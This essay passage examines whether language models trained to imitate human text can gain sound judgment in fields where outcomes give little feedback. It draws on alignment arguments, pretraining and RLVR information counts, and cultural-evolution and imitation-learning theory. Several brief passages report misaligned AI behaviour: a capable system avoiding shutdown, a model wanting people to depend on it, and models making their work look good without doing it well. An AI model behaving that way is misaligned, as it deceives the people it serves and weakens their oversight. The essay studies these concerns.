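# Imitation of human text as a substitute for direct feedback from reality

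## The argument about feedback, and the gap that human text may fill

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue text, most of it written by people. In doing so, they pick up judgments that the writers formed over years of practice, including judgments in fields where the models have never acted or seen the results of any action. Researchers disagree about how far this imitation can replace learning from results, and about whether an AI that gets its skill from people in this way also gets anything like human aims.

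A chess player who tries an unsound opening loses, usually within a few hours, and can replay the game to look for the move that lost it. After a few hundred games, the player has lost often enough through the worst habits to drop most of them. A diplomat who advises a government to make concessions may wait ten years to see how the relationship turns out. By then the other country may have a new leader and the price of oil may have collapsed, and nobody can rerun the decade with a firmer policy to compare. If war comes, the concessions may have caused it, delayed it or made no difference. Even after a long career, a very confident diplomat may have very little evidence about which beliefs were right.

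Feedback from reality here means a consequence in the world that shows a learner whether a belief or action was right. A low-feedback domain is a field where such consequences are rare, late, noisy or impossible to attribute to any one decision. The psychologist Robin Hogarth similarly distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from "wicked" ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid fever. His predictions were always correct because his own hands were spreading the disease. Most fields provide good feedback on some judgments and little on others. For example, a diplomat finds out the same evening whether a remark gave offence but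 may never find out whether the policy behind it was wise.

The difference between such fields can be starker for machines. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, points to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its software included a chess simulator that detected checkmate, so it scored every practice game correctly. Formal mathematics has a similar check in proof assistants, which are programs that verify each step of a proof. Byrnes notes that no such check exists for military strategy, law, macroeconomics or running a business.

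### The "reality hits back" argument

This difference bears on a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. In items 21 and 22, he explains why he expects such a machine's abilities to spread to new situations more readily than its good behaviour.

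The argument assumes that questions of fact have something like a single answer. The environment is one particular way, and only some actions will bring about a given result. Learners that start with very different beliefs should therefore end up with similar ones, if something pushes them toward the truth.

Prediction errors push a learner away from false beliefs, because false beliefs lead to predictions that fail. In machine learning, a number called the loss measures this failure, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the system slightly in whichever direction makes the loss smaller. Yudkowsky extends the point from beliefs to the habits that produce them. A bad way of drawing conclusions also leads to bad predictions, so training gradually removes it too. In the essay, he describes this as "Reality hits back."

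In item 22, Yudkowsky adds the premise that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machinery works, and that this structure suits any orderly environment. A system that acquires it by practising some tasks can do well on tasks it never practised, much as humans walked on the Moon with brains that evolved for other purposes. If all this is right, the result is convergent competence, meaning skill that independent learners all reach because the same answers succeed in the real world.

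On this account, goals are different. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and there are endlessly many possible rankings. Many are stable, meaning that an agent that examined its own ranking would find no reason, by its own standards, to change it. An agent that wanted to cover the Earth in forest would need the same physics as one that wanted to cover it in solar panels, and neither agent's goal would make its predictions fail.

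Training puts some pressure on a system's goals by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, but it can score behaviour only in the situations that come up. Suppose the designers intend a goal U, but a different goal V recommends the same action in every situation that training covers. A system pursuing V then gets the same reward as one pursuing U, so reward cannot be used to distinguish them. The two systems would act differently only in some new situation, perhaps after gaining options they did not have before. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", where alignment means having the aims that people intended.

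Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly one historical case. For a very long time, natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans generally do not want as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. This case fits the pattern, but it is only one example, and natural selection differs a good deal from the training of an AI. Byrnes, who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, thinks the two differ too much for detailed lessons to carry over.

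Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, makes the same argument with a metaphor. Many kinds of training pull systems into the same "attractor well" of good capabilities, because they all teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. The well leaves open what the system aims at, and there is no comparably strong well around the aims that people would prefer. Soares adds that falling into the well tends to break earlier safety training, because a system with almost any aim has reasons to avoid being shut down.

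*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay from the company Goodfire AI, compares two hypothetical models. The first has learned to calculate logarithms, but a quirk in its training data has also given it a habit of guessing that the first digit is 2. When it later uses a wrong logarithm in a simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation comes out badly, and the model looks for the error and learns to distrust the habit. The second model was trained to value niceness but also came to want people to depend on it. It may notice this want, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on what else it wants, and there is no failed simulation to show that the want is a mistake.

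### Beliefs that reality barely tests

Reality also gives little clear feedback on many beliefs. The belief that firmness deters aggression yields predictions, but relevant outcomes occur only a few times in a career, and each has a dozen possible causes. A learner with only those outcomes to go on could hold a wrong theory of deterrence for a lifetime. They would constrain its theory almost as little as Yudkowsky thinks reality constrains an AI's goals.

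The premise that there is a single right answer still holds, because whether firmness deters is a matter of fact, even if which utility function is correct may not be. But the mechanism that was supposed to lead learners to that answer is weaker. One would then expect AI systems to be strong at chess and programming and weak at judging a negotiating position or a research plan.

Yet language models show at least some skill at such things. Byrnes imagines an objector who points out that a chatbot will give a decent answer when asked whether an idea is plausible, and he does not dispute it. Some of this skill may only be apparent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check. That worry is hard to dispel, since the people best placed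 to judge a model's diplomatic advice learned their trade under the same poor feedback as the diplomat.

A sceptic could argue that there is little skill to explain, because experts in low-feedback domains may know very little, and a model that sounds like them knows equally little. Byrnes considers a version of this argument from a cynic who calls fields like economics and military strategy "catastrophic messes" except where bankruptcy or defeat intervenes. He thinks it has a kernel of truth but goes much too far. People also judge ideas by what he calls discernment: whether an idea is plausible and consistent, both with itself and with what is already known. Mathematicians built most of their subject that way, long before proof assistants existed.

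Yudkowsky's item 22 suggests that a system may also sharpen its general reasoning where feedback is plentiful and then apply it where feedback is scarce. A model that reasons badly about treaties probably reasons badly about something testable too, and training on the testable thing may fix the problem. This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because a system cannot work out by general reasoning alone how a particular foreign ministry reacts to a public ultimatum. It has to have seen this happen or read an account by someone who did.

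### How a model comes to learn from people

A model learns from the accounts through imitation learning, which trains it to produce what a demonstrator would produce. How much of its skill comes from imitation depends on the stages in which developers build it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network (a large mass of adjustable numbers) goes through an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares each prediction with what the writer put there and adjusts the numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. The result is a base model. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a handbook on training, explains that a base model predicts text and does not yet respond to a user. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

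Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, so this part is still imitation. Preference tuning uses pairs of the model's own answers and a record of which answer people liked better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether a sum is right or whether software passes its tests, and it earns reward when the check succeeds. The program replaces RLHF's "reward model", which was trained to estimate human approval.

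RLVR is the closest of these stages to the chess player's situation. But it needs a program to check the model's answers, and nobody can write one that checks whether a foreign policy was wise. RLVR can improve a model's diplomatic judgment only indirectly, by improving its reasoning on other things.

Researchers disagree about which training stage contributes most to what models can do. Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that imitation does. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, whereas a long attempt at an RLVR task may end in a single pass or fail. He estimates that even if RLVR took half of the computing power, it might supply only about 0.01% of the information that a model absorbs. He also gives an invented example that measures each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success.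 If random output would solve a task once in 10^100 attempts, a model trained by imitation solves it once in a thousand, and RLVR then raises the rate to 90%, imitation has contributed log₂(10^97), or about 322 bits, and RLVR log₂(900), or about 10.

Byrnes himself says that those last 10 bits are the difference between a model that almost always fails and one that almost always succeeds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, attributes most of the progress in capability during 2025 to longer runs of RLVR. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, because Karpathy is explaining one year's improvement, while Byrnes is explaining where all of the models' ability came from. The dispute matters less for low-feedback domains, which by definition offer few checkable results. Byrnes expects RLVR to produce competence where results are checkable, and imitation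 to produce it where there are human data and human concepts to learn from.

### What the text can stand in for

Imitation changes what the learner gets feedback about. No one can tell a model whether a particular set of sanctions worked. But people have written many memoranda, memoirs, histories and arguments about those sanctions, and the training procedure can check how well the model predicted every sentence in them. The model therefore gets immediate and almost unlimited feedback on what an experienced official would write next, though almost none on which policy works. If generations of officials have learned something from their own failures and from older colleagues, a model that gets good at predicting what they write may acquire some of that knowledge without living through the failures.

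Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to substituting human text for feedback from reality. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argues that nothing in their training on text defines a right thing to say, so they have no ground truth, and without ground truth there is no knowledge. Patel replies that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, good enough to get some answers right, from which it can learn by experience.

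Sutton is correct about what pretraining scores, but a model can still learn about the world from text, because what people write depends partly on what happened to them. How much it learns depends on how closely the writing tracks the events. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which that person applies the lesson, and they call the environment "kind" when the two match. A language model learns from text, but people use it for help with real events, and the two settings can fail to match in ordinary ways. For example, Hogarth and colleagues mention that failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so anyone who learns from the survivors will overrate a new business's chance of success.

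So it is unclear whether imitation produces convergent competence in these fields or only fluency in whatever the experts believe. Yudkowsky doubts that imitation will lead to powerful AI because, he argues (item 32), words expose too little of human thought. It is also unclear which human errors a model would learn. A model that predicts people well will predict their mistakes too, and where most experts share a mistake, the text may contain little to correct it.

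Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's skills but not its goals. But if a model learns its judgment about diplomacy from human writing, it may have picked up human aims from the same source. Some critics of Yudkowsky therefore hope that imitation anchors an AI's values near human ones. The shared source could equally mean that in fields like diplomacy the model's competence is as weakly constrained as its values, since reality does little to correct either.

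## What a model learns when it predicts human text

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token in a list of perhaps 100,000, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer used. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61 nats. A base model learned whatever it knows about diplomacy or French grammar because that knowledge slightly lowered its loss.

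### What the loss corrects

Suppose that in some context the next token is x in a fraction p(x) of human texts, and that the model gives x the probability q(x). The model's average loss is the cross-entropy of p and q, which splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, −Σ p(x) ln p(x). It measures how unpredictable the writers are, and training cannot reduce it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The best predictor therefore gives each text a probability equal to how often people write it.

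Now take a disputed question with two answers, A and B. Of the texts that address it, 70% assert A and 30% assert B, and B is true. A model that gives A 0.7 and B 0.3 has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats.

This equals the entropy, so no model can do better. A model that has somehow worked out the truth and gives B 0.95 has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.05 − 0.3 ln 0.95 ≈ 2.11 nats.

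The extra 1.50 nats are the divergence. Gradient descent would move the better-informed model back toward the majority answer until it gave A a probability of 0.7. The calculation doesn't depend on whether B is true. The loss corrects errors about what people say, so here it heavily penalizes a model for being right about the world.

The example assumes that the model cannot tell one text from another, which is unrealistic. Suppose that a fifth of the texts are specialist reports, of which 10% assert A, and the rest are newspaper columns, of which 85% do. The overall share is still 70%. A model that can recognise a column from its first paragraph can give A a probability of 0.85 in columns and 0.10 in reports, which reduces its average loss from 0.61 to 0.40. So training favours a model that infers who is writing. Such a model will usually assert A after the opening of a column and B after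 the opening of a report, so it has no single answer to the question.

### Where the text depends on the facts

To predict everything people write, a model needs to know facts about the world as well as people's opinions. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points to the results sections of scientific papers, which report what an experiment found, and to news stories, which report what happened on a particular day. If columnists believe A but B is true, the figures in later statistical tables will tend to fit B, even where the table's author believes A. Corrections and retractions also depend on the facts, since people mostly publish them after something turns out to be wrong. The best predictor of all these texts would need to know both what the columnists believe and what is true, and to keep the two apart. It could then represent the truth internally and still write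 A when the context calls for a columnist.

A model can learn things that the text never states. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander describes a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks. In text with lines of a fixed width, the next break depends on how many characters the line already holds. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude represents this count as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line width by rotating such curves. Nobody programmed this method. It emerged in training because keeping count lowered the loss.

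Text gives a model much less training signal for a theory of deterrence than for a character count. Line breaks are so common that training can check thousands of guesses about them in a single document, whereas diplomatic outcomes are rare in text, as they are in life. Suppose that one text in a thousand reports an outcome that bears on the question, and that a model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.3 where a better-informed model would give it 0.95. The first model's loss is about 1.15 nats higher on that text, or roughly a thousandth of a nat higher averaged over all texts. Training does favour the truth here, but so weakly that a model of limited size may well use its capacity for something else.

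The order in which texts present events may help a model learn. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, observes that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. A history of a failed negotiation may mention the failure in its title, so the model predicts the details with the outcome already in its input, and can learn which decisions tend to come before a failure. Shlomi's own example is a chess record that gives the winner's name before listing every move. But a historian who knows that the talks failed will choose details that seem to explain the failure, and a model trained on that history will learn the historian's hindsight along with the facts.

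### Predictor or imitator

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He wrote his post against the common argument that a model imitating human text cannot become more capable than people, because people wrote the text. For example, anyone can write a sentence and have a computer calculate its hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint. If the hash comes first on the page, the model has to predict the sentence from it, which would mean reversing a calculation that cryptographers designed to be irreversible.

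Human mistakes are a more ordinary example, since predicting which mistake a person will make takes a good deal of knowledge about that person, even though making the mistake takes no skill. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if language models solved it by thinking the way humans do.

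Jan Kulveit agrees, in a reply below the post, that the task does not stop at the human level, but he rejects the comparison with humans. He argues that brains also try to predict what the senses will deliver next, and that this task has no ceiling either. For example, one of his friends analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs particle, and needed a mental model of what huge numbers of particle collisions would produce. Kulveit thinks the interesting differences lie in what data a brain or a language model gets and in how it uses its limited resources. In his view, one can learn little about what a limited learner will do from the perfect solution to its task, just as one would learn little about people who try to predict lottery numbers by imagining a mind that could succeed.

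Kulveit distinguishes random errors, which are hardly worth the effort of predicting, from systematic errors, which a model can often predict most simply by emulating the process that produces them. If he is right, a model that predicts a diplomat's characteristic misjudgment may do so by running through something like the diplomat's own reasoning, and may have no better judgment of its own.

Paul Christiano, another commenter, asked whether a model's most useful thinking is what it does internally to predict human text, or the human reasoning it reproduces by predicting that text. He suggested comparing a model's direct predictions of how news stories turn out with the forecasts it reaches by predicting what a person would write while thinking through the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought,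 which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons that they do in people. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, because models also have tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack. In the very long run, he expected models to have almost no use for the human steps.

The dispute is partly about wording. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he had meant only to rebut the argument about a ceiling, and agreed that a more general claim about which task is harder in principle would be false. A later reviewer complained that the title is about what the models are, while the arguments are about their training task. That seems fair, because a training task can reward prediction of any quality, and a particular model may still do most of its predicting by imitation.

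Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this a year earlier, in item 32 of *AGI Ruin*. Despite his doubts about imitation, he wrote that a system could become powerful if it came to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", though it would then no longer really be working by imitation. On this view, a weak model can rely on copying, but to become very strong it would have to understand the people it predicts. Kulveit's point about limited resources suggests that this shift to understanding would come late in low-feedback domains. Understanding a war better than the historians do would lower the loss on the few tokens that record how it went, whereas reproducing the historians' reasoning would lower it on nearly everything else they wrote.

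A base model's predictions become its behaviour without any further step. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model that gives claim A a probability of 0.7 will therefore assert A in about seven continuations out of ten. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that human learning has nothing like it. A person who watches someone else learns to predict sights and sounds, but acts by sending commands to muscles, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People do imitate each other, but they do it because something makes them want to. In Byrnes's example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

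Many neuroscientists think the brain organises itself by predicting its next sensations, and Alexander argues that humans are "next-token predictors" in the same sense as language models. This is compatible with Byrnes's claim, which concerns what happens after the prediction. A student can learn to predict that a professor will defend A and still believe B, but when a base model predicts the professor's defence, it writes that defence itself.

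### The shares of imitation and RLVR

The models that most people use have also gone through post-training, and in July 2026 several writers argued about how much of the models' skill comes from it. Byrnes had given a rough answer in 2025, when he wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* that if a language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that humans would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He supported this with a partly invented example in which about 95% of the credit goes to pretraining, counted in bits as in his 2026 essay.

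Longer solutions inflate this count, because random output is less likely to hit on them. If the solution in the 2026 example were twice as long, random output would find it once in 10^200 attempts instead of once in 10^100. Imitation's contribution would then rise from 322 bits to 654, even if the trained models succeeded as often as before. Many of those bits measure the basic ability to write sentences, which nobody doubts comes from imitation.

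*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord of Oxford Martin AIGI, also compares pretraining with reinforcement learning, by how much information a model can learn per token. In pretraining, the most a model can learn from a token is about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token out of 100,000. Once the model has learned to guess most of the text, the figure is closer to 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on a task that ends in success or failure, the model learns at most one bit from the whole attempt. Ord estimates that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem took more than 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at the longest tasks about a million.

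A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If its chance of success is p, the average information in a result is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, this is about 0.011 bits. For one that writes random tokens, it is practically zero, because the model almost never succeeds and so has almost no successes to learn from. The strongest argument for imitation is that RLVR on language tasks could hardly begin without it.

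Commenters on Byrnes's essay objected that some bits matter more than others. Pretraining teaches a model which pastry a bakery is known for, which takes up bits without making the model any smarter. The ability to reason well might take up very few bits, much as a programmer can write a powerful learning algorithm in a few hundred lines. Another commenter asked why companies would use about a fifth of their computing power on RLVR if it taught so little. Byrnes replied that RLVR changes the model only slightly, but that companies badly want that change. The only cheaper way to get it is to copy a model that already has it, and copying cannot produce a model better than the best existing one.

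*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) offers an explanation for how reinforcement learning achieves so much with so few bits of feedback. Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten. Millidge argues that the single bit from a checked attempt is entirely about success, while pretraining supplies a great many bits about words that matter little to whether a solution works. The pretraining loss counts every token alike, so the few that decide whether the solution works get lost among the rest.

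Millidge supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. The text comes from the same model in both cases, but in the second every token carries information, so by Ord's count it should work far better. Millidge reports that it works less well in practice, which suggests that the difference lies in what is scored during training. The explanation is openly speculative, but it agrees with Ord's caveat that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is information of very little value.

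Experiments have not settled whether RLVR adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Byrnes cites work in which base models could generally solve the same problems as their RLVR-trained versions if they had up to about a thousand tries. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, found a reason for this on mathematics problems: RLVR improved accuracy on the easier questions but reduced it on the hardest. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, could improve both accuracy and the range of problems the model could solve. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue instead that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. This weakens the comparison with base models, because a model with a thousand tries at a short numerical answer will sometimes get it right by luck.

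Evidence also suggests that RLVR-trained models can solve problems that their base models never solve. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new ability. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If RLVR raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 36% of the time, even though the base model could already do every step. But we would normally say that a person who went from finishing no proofs to finishing a third of them had learned something, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability.

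Byrnes also notes that the reasoning that models write out before they answer still looks much like human writing, even though RLVR usually scores only the answer and so does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. One commenter replied that readable reasoning can leave out a lot, since most of a model's computation is never written down. Byrnes partly agrees. He compares a teenager's first notes on number theory with the notes she might write many years later as a professional mathematician, which her younger self could not follow. He thinks RLVR has so far changed models much less than those years would change her. Most of his experimental evidence, as he says, comes from older open models, so it is weaker evidence about models that have had far more RLVR.

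Byrnes and Millidge agree that pretraining has to come before reinforcement learning. Millidge describes reinforcement learning as moving a model a short distance in a very precise direction, which works only if pretraining has already brought it close. When ordinary text does not bring it close enough, developers add "mid-training", which is more prediction, on text that resembles the behaviour they want. They can do this for negotiation as easily as for programming, by collecting better memoirs and case studies. But for negotiation, developers have no checked results with which to then pick out the tokens that matter. A model's judgment about a negotiating position therefore comes mostly from prediction, which gives the decisive sentence in an ambassador's memoir about as much weight as the description of a dinner.

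## When copying others can replace one's own trial and error

People also get much of their skill by copying, often without any evidence that what they copy works. Anthropologists and biologists have studied when copying is useful, and machine-learning researchers have separately studied how programs that copy an expert fail.

### A procedure whose benefit nobody sees

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in parts of the Amazon where most crops do not. Its bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make the root safe in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016; excerpted at length in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*). They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but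 leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

Boiling alone would remove most of the bitterness and prevent vomiting and diarrhoea, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause goitre or paralysis after years of eating manioc. Henrich imagines a mother who tries shorter methods, finds one that removes the bitterness, and spends the time she saves on her children. Her family falls ill years or decades later, when she has little chance of guessing why. She would have done better to copy her elders, even without understanding their procedure, which Henrich calls "causally opaque" because the people who use it cannot readily tell what each step is for.

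Feedback from reality still shaped the procedure. Henrich thinks people tend to copy the healthier and more successful members of their community. Practices that keep families healthy can therefore spread over generations, even if nobody knows which ones help.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans copy as blindly as this. They asked Darna Dufour, the researcher whose cyanide measurements Henrich relies on, whether the final wait changes the bread. She replied that it gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a better texture, and that it takes time but little effort. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, so the cook has some reason to keep each part of the procedure. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it. Even if cooks do wait for better bread, they are getting feedback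 on taste, which happens to favour the safe method, and learning nothing about paralysis.

### Why copying can stop paying

If copying spares people the cost of finding things out, a population that copies should be better off than one that does not. The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that this does not follow. He imagined a species in which some animals learn for themselves and others copy:

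1. The environment is in one of two states, and each state has one right behaviour. An animal has fitness w + b if it behaves rightly and w − b if it does not. In each generation, there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely.
2. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour, at a cost of bc. Its fitness is w + b(1 − c), whatever the other animals do.
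3. A copier pays nothing and does what a random member of the previous generation did. While copiers are rare, that member is almost always an individual learner, so the copier's information is one generation old and its average fitness is about w + b(1 − u). If u is less than c, copiers do better, and natural selection makes them more common.
4. When copiers make up a share p of the population, many of them copy other copiers. The chance that a copier's information is τ generations old is p^(τ−1)(1 − p), and the chance that nothing has disturbed the environment since then is (1 − u)^τ. Adding up all the possible ages gives a copier an average fitness of w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)].
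5. This falls as p rises, and if everyone copied it would be only w, since nobody would be watching the environment. Copiers therefore spread until they do no better than individual learners. At that equilibrium, every animal has an average fitness of w + b(1 − c), just as if copying had never evolved.

For example, let w and b be 1, c be 0.5 and u be 0.1. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.5, and the first copiers have 1.9. Copying spreads until eight animals in nine are copiers. By then the copiers' fitness has also fallen to 1.5, because outdated information lowers it by as much as they gain from not learning for themselves. A quarter of the copiers now have the wrong behaviour, whereas no animal did in a population of individual learners.

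Rogers asked what his model had left out, rather than concluding that human culture is useless. He noted that in the model, successful animals are no more likely than others to be copied, no animal improves on what it copies, and no animal decides whether to copy based on how good the available information is.

Later theorists repaired the model by letting animals copy selectively. One kind of selective learner copies first, tests the copied behaviour and starts its own trials only if that behaviour fails. Suppose that every animal in the example learns this way, and that testing does not reduce fitness and is never wrong. A copied behaviour then fails only when the environment has switched since the last generation, which happens 5% of the time. Average fitness rises to 2 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.975, above the 1.5 that Rogers's copiers end up with. But this strategy needs a quick, reliable test,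 which low-feedback domains lack.

### When the people copied do the selecting

Copying can also work if the people being copied have already selected what works. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, found this in a computer tournament. The 104 entries were strategies for living in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, each with a payoff that could change over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour and learn its exact payoff, watch another agent and get a less reliable estimate of the payoff, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only by using behaviours they knew, and those that earned more left more offspring.

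The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying, whereas the organisers had expected a mixture of trial and copying to win. It won even though copying took as much time as trying something new, and more than half of all attempts to copy in the first stage taught the agent no new behaviour. When Rendell and colleagues changed discountmachine to learn only by its own trials, it came last among the finalists.

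Copying did well because agents mostly used the best behaviour they knew, so that was what others saw. In the tournament, payoffs followed an exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are large. If the average payoff is 1, the best of five behaviours chosen at random is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3, on average. Someone who copies an agent that knows five behaviours therefore gets the benefit of five trials. Copying did badly in further simulations where copiers could not benefit from this filtering.

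Discountmachine also gave less weight to older information. If payoffs change with a probability of 10% per round, it would give a payoff it saw ten rounds ago a weight of 0.9^10, or about 35%, and give the remaining 65% to the estimated average payoff. But like the other winning strategies, it was parasitic, because it depended on others to make discoveries. Populations made up only of the most successful strategies therefore earned less than populations of some lower-ranked ones.

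Writers filter what they pass on in a similar way, since a diplomat's memoir mostly recommends what the diplomat thinks worked. But the agents in the tournament knew from experience how well their behaviours worked. If diplomats cannot tell which of their policies worked, their recommendations pass on their preferences, and a model that learns from them does not benefit from any trial and error.

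### How a copier's mistakes grow

Even a model that copies good experts can do much worse than they do over a long task. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a skilled driver, by predicting what the driver would do. The driver rarely drifts toward the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. A small mistake takes the program into a situation it has hardly seen, where it is likely to make another.

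Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage from a copier's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If a copier errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². Suppose a copier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making its first error at each step, and errs at every step after that. Over 100 steps, it makes about 4.9 errors on average, compared with 0.1 for a copier that recovers immediately. Over 200 steps, it makes about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. This growth must eventually slow, because there cannot be more errors than steps.

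*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduces a remedy called DAgger. The program drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it got into, and the program trains on those answers too. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, the extra error grows only in proportion to the task's length. Asking may not help where even an expert could not recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, asking the expert in this way does no better than plain copying.

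For language models, errors probably grow more slowly than the square of the text's length. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors compound less when a learner chooses among separate options, such as tokens, and that a suitable loss function can remove the dependence on length. The problem is much worse for continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, where errors can grow exponentially and no change to the learning procedure prevents it. Human text also contains many examples of recovery, because people write at length about how they got out of trouble. It has fewer examples of recovery from mistakes that people seldom make, such as basing an argument on a treaty that does not exist.

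### Copying someone who knows more

A copier that predicts the expert perfectly can also go wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so someone who watches the expert open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is in it. Suppose a program that has learned to predict the expert has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize, although the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

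Their second example uses five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A program that copies this expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If the program treats the play as its own, it learns only from the result and lowers the chance for machine 3 to about 8%. If it treats the play as the expert's, it first raises the chance to 60%, because the expert would probably have chosen the best machine. The loss then lowers the chance only to 33%, which is still higher than before the play. In three runs of 20 plays each, the program that treated its plays as the expert's settled on the wrong machine twice, while the other version found the best machine every time.

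A language model can make the same mistake with its own sentences. A diplomat who writes that a minister is ready to compromise has usually heard something to that effect, but a model may write the sentence as a guess and then continue as though it were based on such a report. Ortega and colleagues argue that more text would not fix this, because the writers of that text also knew things that they left out. The effect is negligible where the rest of the text makes clear what the writer knew, and training on a model's own attempts should reduce it where there are results to check. It could get worse if developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, since the new models would treat the earlier models' guesses as evidence. Rogers's copiers had a similar problem once most of the animals they copied were also copiers.

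### Transmission and truth-seeking

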